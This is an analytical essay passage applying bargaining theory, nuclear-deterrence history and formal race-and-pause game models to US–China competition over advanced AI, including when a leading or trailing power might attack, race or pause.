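An advantage in striking first makes this more dangerous. Fearon compares two such states to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose either side would win 65% of the time if it struck first and 35% of the time if it struck second. Fearon's condition for a stable peace is that this difference of 30 percentage points be smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of what is at stake. The two sides can find a division that neither would attack to change if war would cost each of them 20%, for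 a total of 40%, but not if it would cost each of them 10%, for a total of 20%.

Cyberweapons may create a first-strike advantage. Malicious code in an American data center is useful to China only until the Americans find it, and the Americans might attack China's hackers before the hackers can use it. A side that keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike first. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), treats this as a shift in power toward the rival. Fearon doubts that the fear of being attacked first is often enough to cause a war by itself. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders who greatly overrated the benefits of attacking first did not conclude that they had to attack regardless of what diplomacy achieved. He thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to reduce the number of deals that both sides would keep, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

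### The promise a rising power cannot make

Two governments can go to war even without misunderstanding each other. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state and a declining state know exactly how strong each is, how strong each will become and what each wants. In every period, the rising state proposes a division of something valuable, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on. War harms both sides, so both would be better off with some permanent division, but the rising state cannot commit itself to one. Once it is stronger, it will demand more, and the declining state will have to agree.

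Suppose the stake is worth 1 per period, and each side values a period at 0.9 times the one before it (the discount factor). Holding the stake forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. China, the declining side, would have a 40% chance of winning a war now but only a 5% chance from the next period onward. Let *c* be the cost of a war to China. Attacking now is worth 0.4 × 10 − *c*, or 4 − *c*.

If China waits, a war in the next period will be worth only 0.5 − *c* to it. As long as *c* is at least 0.5, China would gain nothing by fighting then, so the United States can take the whole stake in that period without provoking a war. The most the United States can offer China to keep the peace is the entire stake in the first period, which is worth 1. Attacking in the first period is worth 4 − *c*, so China attacks if 4 − *c* is greater than 1, that is, if *c* is below 3.

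For other numbers, let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be China's chances of winning now and later, and let *δ* be the discount factor. China attacks if

*w*₁/(1 − *δ*) − *c* > 1 + *δ* × max(0, *w*₂/(1 − *δ*) − *c*).

The left side is the value of war now. The right side is the best peace the United States can credibly offer, which is everything in the first period and then whatever China could still secure by being ready to fight.

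The war is wasteful because both governments would prefer a permanent division of the stake. If *c* is 2, attacking is worth 2 to China, and the United States could expect at most 6 from a war. Giving China a permanent quarter share would be worth 2.5 to China and 7.5 to the United States. But China would receive very little of its share before the balance shifted, and nothing would make the United States keep to the arrangement afterward.

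Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position may attack even if it doesn't expect its rival to, because it wants to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept. His example is Germany and Austria in 1914. Russia's growing strength would have let it press harder in the Balkans even if it never went to war with them, and a Russian promise to hold back would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. China might likewise fear years of American demands about trade or Taiwan that it could no longer refuse, even if it did not fear an American invasion.

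### Why the speed of the shift matters

Powell found that bargaining fails in several kinds of conflict for the same reason: power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus. That surplus is what remains of the stake after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting. If power shifts more slowly, there is time to compensate the declining side while it can still defend itself.

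Suppose *c* is again 2, but China's chance of winning falls by five percentage points each period instead of dropping from 40% to 5% at once. The United States can keep the peace by giving China 65% of the stake in the first period, then 60%, 55% and 50%, and nothing after that. China ends up just as weak, but it never has to rely on a promise, because it receives each share while it could still gain by attacking.

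In another version of the model, Powell measures the cost of war as the fraction *d* of the stake that fighting destroys. If both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, a shift of size Δ leads to war when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

For a drop from 40% to 5%, Δ is 0.35, so war is worthwhile only if it would destroy less than about 26% of what the two sides are fighting over.

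Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that economic growth almost never shifts power this far this fast. Their objection would also apply to gradual AI progress. If American models improve a little each month and the benefits take years to spread through the economy and the armed forces, the United States and China have time to adjust. An intelligence recursion would be the exception if it gave the leader a decisive advantage within months.

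*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, puts the chance that a country developing it alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage at over 50%. Such a country could ignore every treaty it had signed, since by definition nobody could punish it. According to the essay, rivals might welcome a foreign superintelligence if they were sure its owner would share the benefits and leave them alone, but without that assurance they may prefer a preemptive war.

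### What nuclear weapons and fear do to the threshold

The risk of nuclear retaliation raises *c*, which makes an attack less attractive. Suppose China would lose 1.5 in a conventional war and another 100, ten times the value of the whole stake, if the war turned nuclear. Each percentage point of nuclear risk then adds 1 to *c*, and China would attack only if the risk were below 1.5%.

Fear for survival has the opposite effect. So far, China's worst outcome, apart from the cost of war, has been to get nothing. Suppose instead that American domination is worth −1 to China in every period, whether it follows a defeat or a peaceful surrender. War now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 − *c* = −2 − *c*. Peace is worth at most 1 in the first period and −9 after that, or −8 in total. China therefore attacks whenever *c* is below 6, twice the earlier threshold, and would accept a nuclear risk of up to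 4.5%.

Both calculations assume that China will be unable to resist later. Fearon points out that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the future rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no reason to attack now. A laggard that could credibly commit to resisting later would therefore make both countries safer. China's nuclear weapons may already make such a commitment partly credible.

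### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive AGI

Three decades after publishing his model, Fearon argued in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country with AGI would have to destroy its rival's weapons before they could be used or stop nearly all of them in flight, and he thinks neither is likely.

A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance, so even a very capable AI system would have trouble reliably estimating the chance of success. The target could make this harder by using decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. It could also choose among its plans at random, so that a computer could not predict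 its choice.

A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a country can deliver a bomb without a missile. Fearon suggests that if smugglers can bring in large quantities of drugs, a state might smuggle in small nuclear devices. Russia's worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater.

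North Korea is Fearon's best evidence that a lead in other kinds of power does not cancel nuclear deterrence. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not managed to coerce it into giving up its nuclear program. Fearon compares war between countries without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, which goes to the side willing to accept more risk.

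If he is right, China's power in the earlier example would not fall to 5%. Suppose its arsenal kept its later chances at 35%, with *c* still at 2. The best credible peace would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 to China, more than the 2 it could expect from attacking. China could wait, because it could still resist later.

Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken existing nuclear forces for a while, and that the race to restore them would carry its own risks. He also expects advanced AI to help in conventional fighting over less vital territory, and he sees a danger that both sides will fear a first strike during an intense crisis. His argument is about conquest and coercion, so it would not reassure a Chinese leader who mainly feared that an American laboratory would lose control of its system.

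Even if Fearon is right, leaders still act on what they believe, as Mueller points out. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state expecting to lose its deterrent might feel it had to strike first.

Officials' beliefs about AGI seem to affect what they recommend. In a series of RAND exercises, participants had to advise the American government after the development of AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. People may be bolder in an exercise than in a real crisis, though, because no adversary can retaliate.

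RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of work by Mueller, suggests that uncertainty might make pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Russia's response to American missile defense is an encouraging precedent. Russia feared for its deterrent and built another weapon, which was cheaper than a war, and it could do so without knowing how well the defenses would work. If China were worried about AGI, it could do the same, provided that it expected to have enough time.

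### The leader as the attacker

In Fearon's model, the declining state is the one that attacks. In the AI contest, that could be China if the American lead grows, or the United States if China catches up.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) compares three scenarios and concludes that war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, a term that can also cover sabotage that never grows into a war.

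The analysis depends on four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last.

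By the test for sabotage, a monopolist might be the more likely attacker. A country that already had AGI could use it to plan the attack and to defend itself afterward, so its chance of success would be higher and its expected losses lower. It would also know from experience what AGI could do, while a laggard would have to guess. But a monopolist would have less to fear than a laggard, at least at first, and it would still risk retaliation if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons. Mueller also mentions an attack by a state determined to keep the advantage AGI had given it.

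Import AI concludes that officials must understand how powerful AI may become in order to prepare for it, but that this understanding may also make them more willing to attack a rival. In the United States, the people who make the strongest case for AGI's importance may be making a Chinese project look like a target.

### The record of preventive strikes

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs, in which one state tried to stop another from acquiring a technology that would change the balance between them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes many such attacks and even more plans that were never carried out. The table lists nine cases from his survey and the most recent case, against Iran.

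| Who attacked or considered it | Target | Stronger side | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950s | Soviet Union | United States | No attack |
| United States, early 1960s | China | United States | No attack |
| Egypt, 1967 | Israel | Israel | No attack on the reactor |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | China | Soviet Union | No attack |
| Israel, 1981 | Iraq | Israel | Destroyed the Osirak reactor |
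| India, 1980s | Pakistan | India | No attack |
| Pakistan, 1984 | India | India | No attack |
| United States, 1994 | North Korea | United States | Negotiated agreement |
| Israel, 2007 | Syria | Israel | Badly damaged a reactor |
| Israel and the United States, 2025 | Iran | Israel and the United States | Bombed several nuclear sites |

In each of the three cases that ended in an attack, the stronger side struck a rival that was trying to catch up. Israel already had undeclared nuclear weapons, while Iraq, Syria and Iran had none. These cases therefore fit Burdette and Demelash's finding better than the idea that a desperate trailing side attacks the leader.

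Weaker states have also attacked nuclear sites, but in wars that had already begun. Iran slightly damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, days after Iraq invaded, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War but missed. Fuhrmann notes that weak states often cannot destroy a rival's program without an ally's help. They may therefore have held back because they lacked the means, and China has far more capable hackers and missiles than the weaker states in the table.

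The American cases are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a closing window leads to war. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and a large advantage for years afterward, and it lost both without attacking the Soviet Union. But in a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment it could choose.

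Powell uses the letter to illustrate a second route to preventive war, one that doesn't require a shift in power. A state may prefer to fight a rival once if deterring it forever would cost more. This could matter to a leading AI power that had to guard its laboratories and data centers against sabotage year after year. But Eisenhower did not start the war, and the United States paid for deterrence for nearly four more decades.

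A few years later the United States faced the same choice over China. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb and seriously considered force. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and a raid by Taiwanese saboteurs. American officials decided against an attack, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. China had a small arsenal by 1969, when the Soviet Union considered striking its nuclear sites during a border conflict. The Soviet decision not to attack is consistent with Fearon's view that even a much weaker nuclear state is dangerous to attack, though one case cannot establish why the Soviets held back.

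The Israeli strikes on Iraq and Syria fit the idea of a closing window well. Each country had concentrated the critical part of its program at one main site, and neither was about to build a weapon. Israel needed to destroy only one target in each country, and waiting would have made the task harder. Israel's prime minister had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he refused because he expected a severe political reaction to an unannounced attack on a sovereign country.

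### Fear of retaliation

This history leaves it unclear how much the fear of retaliation deters an attacker. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) uses data on every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. It finds that states were more likely to attack if they expected the target to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. Fear of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Yet in several individual cases, governments held back because of the likely consequences. India approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant but canceled it at the last minute, and fear of condemnation abroad was one reason for its restraint in the 1980s.

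These findings can both be right, since a factor that stopped a few attacks may not show up as a pattern across all the cases. The larger problem in applying the study to AI is that none of the targets it covers had nuclear weapons, so the results cannot show how an attacker would behave toward a country that could answer with a nuclear strike. In terms of the model, the study compares wars with different values of *c* but leaves out those in which *c* would be enormous.

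A history of violent conflict between the two states was among the strongest predictors of an attack. Other researchers later reproduced that estimate using the data and code from the published version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010). American and Chinese troops have fought each other directly, but that was in Korea more than 70 years ago. Governments were also much more likely to consider attacking authoritarian countries than democracies. If the same applies to AI, the United States is more likely to consider attacking Chinese projects than China is to consider attacking American ones.

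### Iran since 2025

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps used their data to assess whether Israel or the United States would bomb Iran. They had found only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, both by Israel, in Iraq and Syria. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, because Iran had never fought a direct war with either country and bombing seemed unlikely to work. Iran had spread its facilities over several sites, probably including some unknown to foreign intelligence.

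Their forecast held for 13 years, until Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites in June 2025. The United States joined in by bombing three nuclear facilities, including the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow. One of the forecast's two conditions had changed by then, because Iran and Israel had fired missiles directly at each other in 2024. The other condition, that Iran's program was dispersed, still held but did not prevent the attack.

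The case shows that a low chance of success may not be enough to deter an attack. Dispersing a program lowers that chance, *s*, but the attacker may still go ahead if it values delay highly enough or expects only weak retaliation. American companies that have copied their models and spread out their chips have made sabotage less useful to China, but they have not ruled it out.

In March 2026, during a further conflict with the United States, Iran also bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A trailing AI power might likewise attack a stronger rival's computing power, though Iran was already at war and was not trying to slow American research. The sites were near Iran and outside American territory, so the attack may be a better guide to what China could do in a crisis than a hypothetical missile strike on Texas.

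Weaker powers have sometimes started the war. Mueller cites Japan, which in 1941 was desperate enough to begin a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. He thinks Chinese leaders could feel the same way if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. Other powers have accepted their decline. Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power without a fight, and the Soviet Union broke up without attacking its rivals, despite having thousands of nuclear weapons. Britain expected to live tolerably well in a world led by Americans, and a laggard in AI that expected the same would have little reason to attack while it still could.

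## What formal models say about racing and pausing from ahead and from behind

If an AI project endangers everyone, each power may have a selfish reason to slow down, even without a threat from the other. Several researchers have modeled this choice, and they disagree about whether the leader's or the laggard's actions matter more. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about whether a pause by one side makes anybody safer and how much of its lead the leader loses by pausing.

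Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, competing teams decide once how much safety to give up for speed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit the paper with first formalizing the race to the bottom on safety. Armstrong and his coauthors also showed that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's progress.

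### Chicken, prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People describe the AI race as one of three games, which differ in how a country would do best to answer its rival.

| Game | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Race | Hold back |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race |
| Trust dilemma | Hold back | Race |

A commitment to race helps a country only in a game of chicken, where the rival responds by holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would race anyway. In a trust dilemma, a rival that would have held back races too, and both countries end up worse off. In that case, a country should instead try to assure its rival that it will hold back.

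*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how the stakes determine which game two equally capable countries are playing. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x*, below 50%, of being first. If both or neither accelerate, their chances are equal. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

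Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 30%, so the left-hand side is 1.6. If *c* is 1, each country gets 6 when both hold back and 5 when both race, but a country that races alone gets 6.6, so both race. If *c* is 3, a country that races alone gets only 4.6, so it will hold back if it expects its rival to hold back. But if it expects its rival to race, it will race too, because it gets 3 by racing and 1.4 by holding back.

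This game can never be chicken, because one reckless country is enough to endanger both. In chicken, either driver can prevent the crash by swerving, but here a country that holds back while its rival races falls behind and is still exposed to the danger.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who favor racing assume, it could also provoke a war, escape its developer's control or destroy democracy at home, so a country should prefer that nobody build it. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a country that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

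The result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If a lone racer got 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each country would race even if it trusted the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any realistic commitment could change a country's payoffs enough when its survival is at stake. They would rely on verification, which doesn't change the payoffs but lets each country see that the other is holding back.

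Countries can also compete through sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation may become possible once the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

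### A model in which only the leader creates the risk

The two countries in Abraham and colleagues' game are interchangeable, so the game cannot show the effect of a lead. Fudenberg and Koh's model can, because its two firms may start at different levels. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 to 1. The model also has a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness. The threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1.

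Let *D* be the distance from the threshold to the frontier, meaning the capability of the more advanced firm. The rate at which disaster strikes is

λ(*D*) = 0 if *D* ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(*D*) if *D* > 0,

where φ never falls as *D* grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Until then, firm *i* earns exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), so its own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

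Only the leader can change *D*. The safety threshold starts to catch up if the leader stops, but if the follower stops, the frontier keeps moving and the danger is unchanged. The follower therefore has no safety reason to slow down, and in the equilibrium with restraint it races until it draws level. The leader may pause until safety catches up, or it may "pace", advancing at speed *g* so that the frontier stays at the threshold. After the follower draws level, both firms pace.

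Whether firms will do this depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. The right-hand column uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | Result | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting restraint is not | Below 0.5 |
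| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and restraint are both equilibria | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Restraint is an equilibrium, and perpetual racing is not | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. Each firm moves faster by 1 − *g*, gains α from its own progress and loses β to its rival's. If the hazard is smaller than this gain, both firms prefer racing to pacing, although the public might not, since the model includes only profits. The upper cutoff is what a firm gains by racing against a rival that will race regardless. The firm bears the loss from β either way, so it compares the hazard with (1 − *g*)α.

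The harm rivals do each other affects only the lower cutoff. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the upper one stays at 1. Firms that gain mostly at each other's expense would therefore benefit from joint restraint even at low risk, but they could also get stuck in a race over a much wider range of risk levels. The United States and China may be in this position if they care mainly about who is ahead.

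### What the leader needs from the follower

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a leader exactly at the safety threshold of 0.20 and a follower at 0.10. The effective hazard is 0.9. If both firms race forever, the leader's future profits are worth 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit. If the leader paces until the follower catches up and both then race, those profits are worth 0.3396. The leader therefore races if it expects the follower never to slow down, even though the difference is only 1.5%.

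If the follower will instead pace once it has caught up, the same formulas give the leader a payoff of about 0.370 for slowing down. The leader makes the same sacrifice whatever the follower does afterward. An unsure leader would do better to slow down if it saw at least a 17% chance that the follower would then pace.

A larger lead makes slowing down less attractive, because the leader has more to lose before the follower draws level. In this example, a leader that is more than about 0.29 ahead does better to keep racing, at least for a while, even if it is certain the follower would pace after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh note that this gives the follower another reason to race, because the leader loses less by slowing down when the gap is small. China could therefore refuse to slow down while behind and still want restraint later.

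Above the upper cutoff, the leader needs no promise from the follower to gain from pacing for a short time before it races again. Even if the follower will never stop, the time without risk is worth more to the leader than the ground it loses.

A pause is harder to start if the frontier is already well above the safety threshold, because existing systems stay dangerous during the pause and the firms give up growth while they wait for safety to catch up. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and two firms are level. They will prefer waiting to racing only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 of a period, where a period is the time a racing firm takes to advance by one unit. The length of a period is arbitrary, so this number can't be used to estimate how many months a real pause could last, but the example shows why a pause becomes less attractive the longer firms put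 it off.

The firms in this model care only about profits. A government would presumably also care about the deaths a disaster caused, which would make it more willing to pace. The model also assumes that the follower can move as fast as the leader. China has far less computing power, so it might catch up slowly. If its top speed were below *g*, the United States could pace forever without losing its lead. The model leaves out sabotage, so a frustrated follower can only race.

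A single company at the American frontier may have little of the leader's power to reduce risk, because several competitors are close behind it. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three labs race through an AI takeoff in 18 months, but a common limit on the share of resources they spend on research extends it to 69 months. Restraint by one lab doesn't slow the race, because the others still gain as much by going faster. All the American companies near the frontier would have to join a pause for it to have the effect that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

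### Stopping for good

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can never resume development once they stop. As before, only the leader's progress creates a risk of disaster, but here the danger ends when development stops.

Each firm compares the growth in its profits from going a little further with the risk of losing everything. If another year of development would raise its profits by 20%, it is willing to accept a risk of up to about 20% in that year. When firms see each other's decisions immediately, the frontier never passes the point where the risk outweighs the growth in profits. A firm that reaches this point can stop safely because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

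If news that one firm has stopped takes time to reach the other, each firm would rather stop second. The frontier keeps advancing while each waits for confirmation that its rival has stopped. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until a disaster occurs.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If the firms' trust that their rival is not crazy is low enough, two rational firms race until disaster is certain. With intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race that way. With high trust, they very rarely race forever. A government that convinces its rival that it cannot stop, as a player in chicken would like to do, makes itself look like the crazy type, which in this model gives the rival less reason to stop.

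When trust is intermediate, monitoring that brings faster news can tempt each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first. Even faster news removes this temptation, because the rival responds almost immediately.

### How long progress can stay hidden

Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, and Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long progress can stay hidden before restraint breaks down. If progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a deployment lag *L*, a firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival then races too, but it cannot close the gap.

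If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain joint restraint at any lag. If it is at or above (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain it at every lag. Between these thresholds, provided the hazard itself never reaches (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain restraint only if *L* is no longer than the limit *L*\* at which secret racing is worth as much as continued pacing.

Suppose again that α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 1/2, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9. *L*\* is then about 0.61 of a period, long enough to build a secret lead of about 0.30. If the hazard is 0.6, *L*\* is only about 0.09. When the danger is smaller, cheating is more tempting, so hidden progress must be detected sooner.

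Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a firm may benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress before it deploys a model, and they suggest embedding outside evaluators in laboratories. The firm can still develop at any speed, but its rival can respond before a secret lead grows large. In a race between countries, this works only if the other government trusts the evaluators and receives their findings quickly.

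### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower adds no danger until it catches up. Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, which each choose once whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. They allow for a more dangerous laggard, which may win by cutting corners.

Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* measures the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose *C*. A winner that paused to maximize safety never loses control, while one that raced loses control 15% of the time, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.

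If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is technological uncertainty. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *e*^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

Suppose *P* is 90%, *W* is 1 and *C* is 2. If the frontrunner pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33% and its expected payoff from 0.10 to 0.18, so the laggard races. The frontrunner still does better to pause, because its expected payoff is 0.57 if it pauses and 0.47 if it races too. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

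The leader's pause reduces the danger even if the laggard keeps racing, because the reckless laggard probably won't win. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if both race, about 5% if only the leader pauses, and 14.6% if only the laggard pauses. This is close to Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion that the leader's restraint matters most, though in this model a laggard can cause a disaster without first catching up.

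Roussel and colleagues call their other three situations Preemption, in which both states race; Trust, in which each does whatever it expects the other to do; and Safe Harmony, in which both pause. Their formulas give these ranges of *C* when *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1:

| Frontrunner's chance of winning when both choose alike | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
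| 70% | Below 2.6 | – | 2.6 to 4.9 | Above 4.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | – | Above 3.7 |

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause, the opposite of Fudenberg and Koh's result. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues assume the frontrunner keeps most of its advantage during a pause. With *P* at 90%, a frontrunner that pauses still wins two times in three against a laggard that races. In Fudenberg and Koh's restraint equilibrium, the leader waits until the follower has caught up completely. A pause much shorter than the American lead would fit Roussel and colleagues' assumption better, and one as long as the lead would fit Fudenberg and Koh's.

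A smaller winner's advantage makes both states more willing to pause. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.5, the value of *C* at which both pause drops from 3.7 to 1.3 in the 90% case. Greater uncertainty also makes them more willing to pause, because cutting corners then improves the laggard's odds less. If σ doubles and the lead Δ stays the same, the value of *C* at which both pause drops from 3.7 to about 1.6.

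Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would make a joint moratorium more plausible. They cite open letters, American opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't measure *C* for either government and reveals very little about Beijing. The game also gives each state only one decision and assumes that both know the size of the gap.

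*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, examines when a laggard would cut corners on safety. In its model, players learn more about a technology over time. At each stage, a player can wait, deploy a safer version or deploy a more capable version that is more likely to cause a shared disaster. A laggard deploys the riskier version if it strongly opposes its rival and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. It holds back if it is far behind or the rivalry is moderate.

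Catching up can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. A bitter rival that is just behind may stop taking dangerous risks once it draws level. But if a rival is too far behind to try to compete, its progress creates a close race. An American lead of four to nine months could be in the dangerous range, but the paper by Stafford and colleagues can't be used to check this because it doesn't measure the gap in months.

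They also find that better safety research can increase the total risk. If the technology becomes moderately safer, states may deploy versions that they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about the effect of safety research on the race itself. If the threshold's speed *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in their example, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant hazard of 0.45, only racing is stable before this change, and perpetual racing is no longer stable after it.

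### When waiting makes nobody safer

In Tan's model, a larger catastrophe does not make anyone more cautious. Two states are close to deploying AGI. The one that deploys pays an investment cost *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, it is worth *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. If it is unsafe, both states lose *D* (which here means the cost of disaster). Their payoffs are

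leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

Each state compares its payoff from leading with its payoff from following. Both payoffs include the expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels out. The states therefore rush to deploy once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however large *D* is.

Suppose π is 80%, *D* is 100, *I* is 8 and the winner takes everything. A state would deploy once *V* passes 10, even though deploying has a negative expected payoff until *V* reaches 35. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *V* is 20, for example, a state expects −12 from deploying and −20 from letting its rival deploy, so each state prefers to go first. If *D* rises to 1,000, the first threshold stays at 10 but the second rises to 260.

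Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not attack can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth 0, and with the same numbers a first strike would make sense only if *V* were above 35. A larger *D* raises this threshold, so in this case fear of disaster deters a first strike.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

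Tan's result holds only if waiting leaves the risk unchanged because the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system just as soon. This may be true when the two states are level, but a state that is well ahead can use its lead to make its system safer. Suppose the rival could not deploy for a year, and a year of safety research would raise π from 80% to 95%. With *V* at 20 and *D* at 100, the leader would do better to wait, since it would get −12 by deploying now and 6 by deploying after the research, ignoring the cost of delay.

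Tan accepts that the leader can ignore the competition and concentrate on safety if reliable monitoring shows that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. Tan therefore disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mostly about who can deploy and when. In their model, the leader's pause lowers the risk because nobody else is at the frontier, whereas in Tan's a second state is ready to take the leader's place.

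Monitoring may have the opposite effect near the end of the race. Tan expects a laggard to deploy an unsafe system in desperation if it sees that its rival is about to succeed. A leader could therefore safely use its lead to pause early on, but showing that it was nearly finished might frighten the laggard into doing this.

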